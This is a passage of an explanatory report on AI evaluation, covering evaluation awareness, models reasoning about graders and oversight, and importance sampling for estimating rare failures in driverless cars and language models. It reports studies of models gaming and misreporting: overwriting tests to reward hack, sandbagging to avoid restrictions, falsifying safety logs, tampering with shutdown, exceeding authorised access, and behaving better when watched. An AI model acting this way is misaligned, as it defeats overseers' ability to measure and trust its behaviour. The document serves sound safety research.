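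Another option is to let the misbehaviour develop by itself. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) uses programming tasks with a loophole that lets the model overwrite the tests. The researchers neither mention cheating in the prompt nor train the model on examples of it. The model learns to cheat because training rewards high scores, which is also how unintended reward hacking arises. The cause is much closer to that of a natural failure, although the researchers planted the loophole. A monitor tested on this model would still face mainly one type of hack, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that success on one type may not carry over to others.

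## Do language models behave differently in staged cases than in real use?

A language model may detect signs that a session is staged, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If it then acts differently, the test will not show how it behaves in deployment, even if real users encounter the same situation. A simple driving program, by contrast, responds to simulated sensor data just as it would to real data. "Awareness" and "suspicion" here refer only to what a model writes, does or represents in its activations, not to any inner experience.

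Staged tests can understate or overstate how often a model misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of the coding sessions it believes are real, and it suspects that 40% of staged sessions are tests. If it never cheats when it suspects a test, it will cheat in 6% of all staged sessions. If it cheats in 20% of the sessions it suspects, because nothing real seems to be at stake, it will cheat in 14% of all staged sessions. If it cheats 10% of the time either way, its suspicions don't affect the result. To correct a test result, a developer would need to know how often the model suspects a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

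### Measuring suspicion

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) that the answer doesn't reveal what the model recognised during the task. The answer can also be wrong. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), it confidently rated some real coding sessions as tests.

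Developers more often search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested than ask it afterwards. The model makes these remarks during the task, but it can act on a suspicion without writing it down. The two methods can also show opposite trends in how aware newer models are of being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

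Kissane and colleagues instead gave a language-model judge pairs of transcripts, one staged and one real, and asked which was more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the staged transcript, so it would be about 50% if the judge couldn't tell staged from real. Because the judge has to choose, it can't label every transcript a test. But the judge compares two whole transcripts, while the model under test sees one session as it unfolds, so a low win rate doesn't prove that the model under test detected the staging.

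Reading the model's activations may not avoid these problems. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models to separate benchmark questions from real conversations. At the best layer of each model, the AUROC was above 0.7. But the correlation between the probe scores and what the models wrote was below 0.19 in every model and layer. The probes may also partly detect differences in subject and style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat.

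Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a better label to check such probes against. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a "§" in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. With a prompt that reminded the model of this rule, the sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It appeared in only 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and in 14.8% of its answers to real conversations from WildChat. The model apparently relied on whether a prompt looked like an exam question. Some WildChat users may also have been testing the chatbot. Donnelly and colleagues then used three families of methods to predict the sign from the model's activations before the model wrote it, and none worked reliably.

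### Making coding audits look real

Kissane and colleagues ran the staged sessions with a program called Petri. One language model, the auditor, set up the task, played the user and made up the results of the commands that the tested model ran. Each session contained a real bug, such as a fault in a plotting library, and a test that no correct repair could pass. The user asked the model to fix the code without changing the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the tested model and the judge of realism.

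The researchers ran ten sessions for each of five such tasks, and the judge compared each session with 25 of Kissane's sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. As the previous section noted, realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor was given real system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), tool definitions and codebases instead of inventing everything. Providing these materials worked better than having another model send unrealistic messages back to the auditor for rewriting.

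The judge's explanations suggest why. With real materials, they cited a session being "too clean" much less often, and odd user behaviour or artificial pressure less often. They cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a large codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of. Real materials helped less in chat. Realism barely improved when Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor examples of real users' messages for tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

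Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly as the sessions became more realistic. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hacked slightly more in the more realistic sessions, but the margin of error was wide.

This is weak evidence that realism makes no difference. With 50 sessions in each condition, a rise in the hack rate from 40% to 60% would reach statistical significance only about half the time. The judge could still pick out the staged session in two-thirds of pairs, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether a session is staged or real. They had also told the auditor to try other wordings if the model behaved well, and to stop once it hacked. The hack rate therefore measures how often repeated attempts produced a hack, which may depend less on realism than the model's response to a single ordinary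 request does.

The study's win rate measures only how realistic a session looks to a judge. A session can look realistic without convincing the model under test, and a model that is convinced may still behave as it would in an obvious test. To learn whether models behave the same in staged and real sessions, researchers would have to count failures in both on similar tasks, or vary how strongly the model suspects a test while keeping the task fixed.

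### When the task gives the test away

Real materials did little to raise the win rate in a scenario with higher stakes. Claude Sonnet 4 was working through coding tasks when it received an alert that a newer model would replace it, and it had the chance to tamper with the shutdown program. For this scenario, the judge compared the staged sessions with a mixture of ordinary coding sessions, harmful requests from WildChat, and WildChat conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. The win rate was near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0%, and adding real materials to the new version raised it only to 19.3%.

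*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reaches a similar conclusion from tests of open models, whose awareness of being evaluated depended on how plausible the task was rather than on how realistic the scenario was.

Some real events are implausible too. When the judge compared real transcripts with each other, it tended to pick the harmful conversations as the staged ones. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias than Sonnet 4.5, so the bias depends partly on which model is the judge. Kissane and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real harmful conversations. Both models' outputs mentioned that they might be in a test, but only about 1% of the time.

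Staged harmful requests should therefore not have to pass for real as often as routine coding sessions do. If genuine harmful requests are judged more realistic in only 20% of comparisons with mixed traffic, staged ones that also reach 20% are about as realistic as they can be on this measure. Some real users who send harmful requests will also make the model suspicious, and that suspicion could affect its behaviour. Removing all suspicion from a test might then make the test less representative of real use.

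### Changing the model's suspicion

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, directly altered test awareness in three open models. They trained a probe to distinguish passages in which the models reasoned about being tested from passages in which they only worked on the task. They then edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken the pattern the probe had found, which is a form of *steering*.

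They measured the effect on 150 pairs of harmful requests, such as forging an academic transcript with a document tool. One version of each request named a real institution, such as Stanford University, and the other named an obviously made-up one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often the models carried out the requests.

| Model | Institution | Less awareness | Unmodified | More awareness |
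|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 29% | 36% | 56% |
| QwQ | Made-up | 53% | 70% | 85% |
| Qwen3 | Real | 42% | 20% | 22% |
| Qwen3 | Made-up | 68% | 38% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 9% | 12% | 28% |
| Distill-Qwen | Made-up | 15% | 21% | 40% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen complied more often when steering made them more aware of being tested, so a test they recognised could make them look more dangerous than they are in use. Qwen3 complied about twice as often when steering made it less aware, so a recognised test could make it look safer, and no single correction would work for all three models. Naming a made-up institution also raised compliance in every unmodified model, though forging a document from a university that doesn't exist is arguably less harmful, so a model might reasonably treat it differently.

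However, steering changed both how often the models suspected a test and how often they treated the request as hypothetical, so the two effects are hard to separate. On HarmBench, steering could lower the share of QwQ's answers that showed test awareness from 23% to zero or raise it to 55%, but Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in how often the models carried out the harmful tasks. They suggest that long, partly compliant answers may have been hard for their judge to classify.

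An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a result more like Qwen3's. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with, for example, "fake or suspicious content". The model then made fewer remarks about testing and misbehaved more. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tested the model before release, likewise couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). But a model that is worse at noticing suspicious content may also be worse at noticing harmful requests, and would then misbehave more in real use too. The increase in misbehaviour may therefore overstate the effect of awareness.

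Two other experiments changed the model's written reasoning and came to different conclusions. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts that led models to give wrong answers on purpose. Replacing the reasoning about the test with clean reasoning restored the right answer in 2,402 of 2,419 samples. But the replaced reasoning often included the plan to answer wrongly. The keywords used to find this reasoning included "wrong answer" and "threshold" as well as "being evaluated". The result is good evidence that the models acted on their written plans, but weaker evidence that they made those plans because they suspected a test.

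In the other experiment, Montoya, Haskins and Adams (*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*) trained models to write type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable remark about testing. The models still used type hints more often in tests, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. In this experiment, the behaviour was a trained habit that the models could carry out without writing a plan.

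Removing a model's remarks about being tested may not remove its suspicion. Kissane and colleagues tried an auditor that went back and rewrote its message whenever the model mentioned a test. The remarks became rarer, but the researchers abandoned the approach. If only sessions without such remarks are kept, the model may have suspected nothing in them, or it may have suspected a test without writing so.

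A model may also misbehave because that seems to be what the tester wants. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic seemed better at detecting signs of a test. Steering a small open model, GPT-OSS-20b, towards sycophancy raised its awareness of being tested about as much as steering it towards scheming, so high awareness alone doesn't show that a model is hiding something. If a sycophantic model misbehaves because a scenario seems to invite it, the test will overstate how often the model misbehaves with users who want honest work.

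### Reasoning about graders and oversight

A model can adjust its behaviour by considering only whether anyone will check its work, without deciding whether it is in a test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario's story, by analogy with a player who uses knowledge from outside a game to choose a move in it. For example, a model given an impossible coding task reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer.

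Schoen (Apollo Research) and Nitishinskaya (OpenAI) studied OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, before any safety training. During part of this training, o3 became more likely to state that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model behaves as intended. The share of alignment-test runs in which it did so rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training tasks included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero in tests of ability. Metagaming in the broader sense increased in both kinds of test.

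Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase. In one scenario, in which a model can falsify safety logs, metagaming rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The increase also depended on incentives. In a set of questions where the model learned that a high score would block its release, it reasoned more and more about being tested as training went on. This did not happen when a low score would block its release.

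More metagaming did not reliably lead to better or worse behaviour. In several scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour ended about where it started. The later stages of training, which included alignment training, also had mixed effects.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
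| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya caution that the apparent success in the log scenario may mean either that the model learned to behave well for good reasons or that it learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. The difference matters in real use because a model that behaves well only when it expects someone to check could misbehave with a customer whose data is too sensitive to log. A test that the model mistook for real use might not expose this unless the model also believed that nobody was watching.

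During training, o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" in its reasoning to refer to oversight outside the scenario. A search for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed these terms, which the researchers found only by reading extensively. Metagaming also occurs occasionally in OpenAI's real traffic, so it isn't confined to staged cases.

### Tests of the latest models

Developers now routinely report evaluation awareness but say less about its effects. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a model with interpretability tools examine transcripts of staged audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the audited model internally represented the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

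These figures come from cheema (2026), who criticises the system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* because Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. The objection is fair, because in the earlier example the same share of suspected tests could produce a cheating rate of 6% or 14%, depending on what the model did when it suspected a test. The 43% also depends on how well the tools read the model's internal state. Donnelly and colleagues' results are a reason for caution here, though they come from other methods and a much smaller model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

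OpenAI based one of its recent tests on a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its released products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The incident is good evidence that such a failure is possible. But the drop to zero could mean that the newer model respects limits, recognises this kind of test, or both. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

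According to Heidari and colleagues, an independent evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals, partly so that they can steer models during alignment tests. An evaluator with that access could run the same audit with the model's awareness of being tested increased and then reduced, and report both failure rates. If the rates were close, this awareness would matter less. If they were far apart, the evaluator would at least know whether the failure rate from the ordinary audit was likely to be too high or too low. The evaluator would also have to steer the model by the same amount in an unrelated direction, to rule out damage from the steering itself.

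## Can a failure rate be calculated from failures that were searched for?

Even if a system behaves the same way in tests as in deployment, the share of tests it fails is not its failure rate in deployment, because the testers chose the cases. They can correct for that choice if they know how common each case is in the tests and in deployment.

Let *p*(*x*) be the share of deployment cases that are of kind *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the system fails in such a case. The true failure rate is a sum over every kind of case:

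*r* = Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*).

Suppose the testers draw cases of kind *x* with frequency *q*(*x*) instead. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

*r* = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*).

The fraction in brackets is the importance weight. To estimate the true failure rate, the testers add up the weights of the failed tests and divide by the total number of tests, including those the system passed. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. The estimate is unbiased, which means that if the testers repeated the procedure many times, the average of their estimates would approach the true rate.

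### A worked example

Suppose a driverless car makes three kinds of trip, and its developers test each kind 10,000 times.

| | Share of trips | Chance of failure | Failures per million trips of all kinds | Expected failures in the tests | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 2.997 | 0.030 |
| Heavy rain | 0.09% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.0027 | 0.027 |
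| Hidden pedestrian | 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 0.0003 | 0.030 |

The true rate is 2.9 failures per million trips. The tests should produce about 110 failures in 30,000 runs, a rate about 1,265 times higher than the true one. About 91% of the test failures involve the hidden pedestrian, compared with 34% of the failures on the road.

Each kind of trip makes up a third of the tests, so an ordinary trip has a weight of 0.999 divided by one third, or about 3. The weighted failures in the last column add up to 0.087, and dividing that sum by 30,000 gives the correct rate of 2.9 per million.

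But this calculation uses expected numbers of failures. The expected number in the 10,000 ordinary tests is 0.01, while the actual number must be a whole number. There is a 99% chance that the car will pass all of these tests. The estimate will then be about 1.9 per million, because it counts the risk from ordinary driving, a third of the total, as zero. In the other 1% of cases, a single ordinary failure adds 100 per million and raises the estimate to about 102. The average over many repetitions is still 2.9 per million, but almost every repetition gives an estimate that is too low.

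The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the problem, because a 95% confidence interval based on the failures that occurred would run from about 1.3 to 2.5 per million, which excludes the true rate.

If the developers see no failures, they can at least put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the car fails with probability *f* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so *f* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the developers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

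For the 10,000 ordinary trips, the limit is 300 per million, or about 100 times the car's true overall rate. Lowering the limit to one per million would take three million ordinary trips without a failure. By the same arithmetic, a fleet would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a good chance of seeing another collision like Cruise's.

The 3/*n* rule applies only to independent trials drawn from the kind of case whose failure rate is being estimated. Neither 10,000 repeats of the same ten routes nor 10,000 tests with hidden pedestrians would justify applying the limit to ordinary driving.

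Finding out what causes the ordinary failures would improve the estimate with far fewer tests than running more of the same kind. Suppose they all happen when low sun shines into the camera, which occurs on one ordinary trip in 10,000. The car must then fail on about one in 100 of those trips, and 10,000 tests in low sun would produce about 100 failures. The methods below are designed to find such conditions automatically.

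### What the weights require

Every case that can fail in deployment must have some chance of appearing in the tests. If *q*(*x*) is zero, the case never appears, and no weight can correct for its absence. A search that varies only pedestrians' movements and sensor errors, for instance, will never produce a school bus with its stop arm out.

The testers also need to know both frequencies. If heavy rain were three times as common as they thought, the car's true failure rate would be 4.7 per million instead of 2.9. A developer who wants to launch in a rainier city can use the same calculation to reuse the old tests with new weights. Finding *q*(*x*) can be as hard as finding *p*(*x*). A red-teamer who tries whatever comes to mind has no record of how likely each attempt was, so nobody can weight the results afterwards.

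Weighting can correct for how often each case occurs, but not for differences between the system's simulated and real behavior. In the small-car experiments, the lidar program never failed in simulation, so any weighted average of its simulated results would give a failure rate of zero, although it failed half of its real runs.

### Faster driving tests

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied importance sampling to a simulation of six cars on a two-kilometre stretch of California highway. They modelled normal driving by training neural networks to imitate drivers in recordings of real highway traffic. They then used the *cross-entropy method*, which simulates many runs, picks out the most dangerous, makes the conditions in those runs more likely, and repeats. The resulting traffic tended to box in the tested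 car, and the vehicles behind it drove 20% faster.

The study counted a run as dangerous if the tested car came within a fraction of a second of a collision. It compared three estimates for a driving program that relies on lidar, using a threshold of 0.14 seconds.

| Method | Runs | Dangerous runs per million, with standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 |
| Normal traffic | 100,000 | 20.0 ± 14.1 |
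| Altered traffic, weighted | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |

The estimate in the second row is based on two dangerous runs. Normal traffic would need about 2.5 times as many runs to match the precision of the third row. Across O'Kelly and colleagues' experiments, altered traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as normal traffic.

The results for a second program, which steers from camera images, are less reassuring. The weighted estimates were lower than those from normal traffic at all four thresholds, by between a third and a little over half. Some of this gap could be chance, especially since the same runs were used for all four thresholds. But we would also expect the estimates to be too low if the altered traffic rarely produced some kinds of dangerous run.

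O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the result is meaningful only if one can estimate the distribution of normal traffic. In their own model, the drivers' behaviour came from recordings, but they chose the distributions of the cars' starting positions and speeds themselves rather than estimating them from data.

A later method, described in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), made a much larger difference. The surrounding cars drive normally almost all the time, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. If a driver would naturally have a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in at that moment, and the network raises it to 1 in 2, then the weight of the whole test is multiplied by 1/5,000 when the car does cut in.

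Feng and colleagues simulated a car driving 400 metres of two-lane highway in tests designed to make crashes more likely. The car crashed in 0.32% of these tests, about 20,000 times its crash rate in normal traffic, so each crash had to count, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. After this weighting, the results agreed with those of 234 million tests in normal traffic, both overall and for each type of crash. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests, compared with 190 million in normal traffic.

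They also found that causing more crashes did not necessarily make the estimate more accurate. In one version of the training, the network learned from tests in which it controlled the traffic itself. The crash rate in these tests rose as training went on, but the weighted estimate ended up too low. The final version instead learned from tests in which a fixed rule controlled the traffic.

Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks while feeding its software virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Nobody can check these estimates directly, because each check would take more than 20 million runs with normal virtual traffic.

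The crash rates cover only part of what can go wrong on the road. Feng and colleagues varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather, road signs or temporary changes such as roadworks. The method could in principle include dark traffic lights and closure signs, but its users would have to think of them and find out how common they are.

### Rare mistakes by language models

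Language models' failures can also depend on a few details of the input. For *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in simple maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, were on versions in which two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. In one case, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

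Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to concentrate their tests on such numbers, then weighted the results. In the best case, this cut the model runs needed for a given precision by a factor of 156. The extra precision also revealed differences between models that an ordinary test would miss. On another problem, one model failed on 0.061% of versions and another on 0.025%.

To keep rare failures from receiving very large weights, Kim and colleagues mixed some cases from the original distribution into their tests. If a tenth of all tests come from the original distribution, *q*(*x*) is at least a tenth of *p*(*x*), so no weight can exceed 10. This wouldn't help in the driving example, where the largest weight is only about 3 and the problem is that ordinary failures rarely appear in the tests.

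The frequencies in this experiment are exact because the researchers made every version of a problem equally likely. Real users have no reason to ask about each version equally often. If they asked about two sevenths half as often as the test assumes, the failure rate on the juggling problem would be about 40% lower.

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response.

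To measure rare unsafe responses with fewer samples, researchers steered a copy of the model to make it less safe, collected its responses, and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the copy. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method suits language models because they assign a probability to every possible next word, so a tester with access to these probabilities can calculate exactly how likely each model was to write a given response.

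It is much harder to know how often each prompt occurs. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make the new versions more effective. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, one rewording raised Llama's estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in 7 million to one in 700. A probability of one in 7 million is too low to check with 10,000 ordinary samples, but the researchers confirmed that the most dangerous rewordings produced harmful responses sooner.

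An accurate probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what happens when many people ask for the same thing in their own words. Angell and colleagues leave modelling real users' prompts to future work. A developer whose product is already in use can take prompts from past conversations, as deployment simulation does.

### Failures that the search reaches by the wrong route

A search can produce many failures of one type and still miss the way that type usually happens. Suppose a model deletes a user's files in two situations that contribute equally to the true rate. If the search often produces one situation and almost never the other, the weighted estimate will usually be about half the true rate for any practical number of tests.

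EleutherAI, a research group, faced this problem when trying to detect reward hacking early in training. It trained a small open model on programming tasks whose automatic checks had known flaws, and each prompt contained a hint about the flaw. To make hacks more common, it trained a second copy of the model to write hacks, then started the first model's reasoning with the opening words of the second's. It weighted each hack by how likely the first model was to write those opening words on its own. The table compares the resulting estimates with the rates measured by running the model many times without the borrowed openings.

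| Checkpoint in training | Weighted estimate, hacks per million attempts | Measured hacks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 6 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 25 | 310 | 11,000 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 76 | 1,400,000 | 350,000 |

The early estimates were between several hundred and about 100,000 times too low. The last estimate is impossible because it implies more hacks than attempts. Such estimates can occur because a few hacks with large weights dominate the total, as the single ordinary failure did in the driving example.

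EleutherAI found why the estimates were low by reading the hacks that the model produced without borrowed openings. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning before 62.5% of these hacks contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". The model had been reasoning normally and happened to write code that took advantage of the flaw, whereas the borrowed openings steered it towards planning a hack from the start. By checkpoint 44, the reasoning before only 17% of the hacks lacked such words, and the estimate was much closer to the actual rate.

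In this case, the synthetic failures had a different cause from those that occur unprompted. METR's induced sabotage differed from real coding sessions in a similar way.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Using only the first few checkpoints, EleutherAI correctly separated six cases in which a type of hack later became common from ten in which it did not. But only two of those ten came from the model trained to hack. The other eight came from models trained on different material, which made them much easier to distinguish from the six.

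Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to make such searches less likely to miss common routes to failure. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, they adjust a copy of the model until the failure becomes common, and limit how far the copy departs from the original if a few samples start to dominate the estimate. They tested this on events whose true probabilities they could establish separately, such as the appearance of particular tokens. For the rarest events, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

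The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were off by a factor of about 16 or less, on average. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not one in a million from three in a million.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids using an altered model. The original model writes many answers at once, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method copies unfinished answers that look likely to end in a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to keep their total the same. For example, if four copies replace an answer with a weight of 1/100, each copy has a weight of 1/400.

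A poor method for picking promising answers doesn't bias the estimate, but it will still miss most rare failures. The developer can also change the definition of a failure later and reuse the same answers. Reusing answers from an altered model can go wrong, because the search may have neglected answers that only the new definition counts as failures.

Accurately measuring a model's rate of reward hacking would not be enough to predict what happens later in training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with planted loopholes and looked for the point at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Models that hacked more at the start did not always reach that point sooner, and changing the order of the tasks or the learning rate could make it come much earlier or later.

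Their simulator learns from a few complete training runs how hacking spreads from one task to others. For new training set-ups, its prediction of the median point at which hacking took over had a relative error of 11.3%. It doesn't correct for failures having been searched for, and it needs earlier runs in which the same loopholes led to hacking, so it can't predict hacking through a loophole that nobody has found.

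### Forecasting from a small sample

A developer can also test a system on typical cases and extrapolate to failures too rare to appear in the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by measuring how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if it hasn't produced one yet, and then tracking how the highest of these probabilities grow with more prompts.

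Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the 1% most likely to produce dangerous instructions each have at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of doing so, and the top 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the group becomes ten times as selective. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to keep falling by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in selectivity.

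| Share of prompts | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Top 0.1% | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore produce dangerous instructions about once in 60 tries, even though the developer may have seen no such answer in the test.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low about a third of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts gave forecasts that were too low 72% of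 the time.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, its forecasts correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. A developer therefore can't use prompts that a search has selected for causing failures, because the growth in their success rates would reflect the search instead of real use. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, and people trying to misuse a model will adapt to whatever it refuses. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the sample, far fewer than a popular chatbot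 receives.

### Testing by expected use

Software engineers had to choose between searching for failures and sampling normal use long before language models existed. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, advocated dividing development and testing effort according to how people will use a program. An *operational profile* describes that use by listing everything the program does and how often it does each thing. In an example from his later slides, Musa (1999) assigns a probability of 0.18 to an answered voice call, 0.17 to an unanswered one, and 0.15 to a fax, with other operations making up the rest.

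When one action affects the next, a simple list is not enough. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes usage models, which give the probability of moving from each state of a program to the next. A tester can generate realistic sessions by following these probabilities. Usage models are the software counterpart of the traffic models that O'Kelly and Feng built from recordings.

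Debug testing looks for failures wherever they are easiest to find. The argument for it is that finding bugs matters more than measuring them. In *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues compare debug testing with operational testing by how reliable the program is after programmers have fixed every failure the tests revealed. They find that the better method depends on which bugs the program has.

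In the driving example, 30,000 tests split evenly among the three kinds of trip would almost certainly reveal the problems with rain and hidden pedestrians. Fixing both would reduce the failure rate from 2.9 to 1.0 per million trips. If the developers instead tested 30,000 random trips, they would have only about an 8% chance of seeing any failure, so they would probably fix nothing.

Suppose a program has one bug that affects one use in 1,000 and 50 others that each affect one in 10 million. If a search finds all 50 rare bugs but misses the common one, fixing them lowers the failure rate from 1,005 to 1,000 per million uses. Running 5,000 tests drawn from normal use has a 99% chance of finding the common bug, and fixing that bug alone lowers the rate to 5 per million.

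Developers rarely know in advance which situation they are in, so they have good reason to use both methods. *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability* (Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2013) proposes a way to do so.

Repairs also make the old estimate outdated. Suppose the developers of the driverless car fix the problems with rain and pedestrians, then run the same 30,000 tests again without a failure. The 3/*n* rule then puts the failure rate for each kind of trip below 300 per million. Heavy rain and hidden pedestrians are rare, so they can add at most 0.27 and 0.03 failures per million trips to the overall rate. Ordinary driving could still add as many as 300 per million, and the developers can lower that limit only by testing many more ordinary trips or by learning what makes those trips fail.

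## Do pre-release tests of language models predict failure rates after release?

If testers draw their cases at random from real use, they don't need to weight them, because each kind of case already appears about as often as it does in real use. Testers can't sample real use of a model that isn't public yet, but they can sample real use of its predecessor. In a study OpenAI published in June 2026, Williams and colleagues used conversations with older versions of ChatGPT to forecast how often newer versions would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

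### Replaying old conversations

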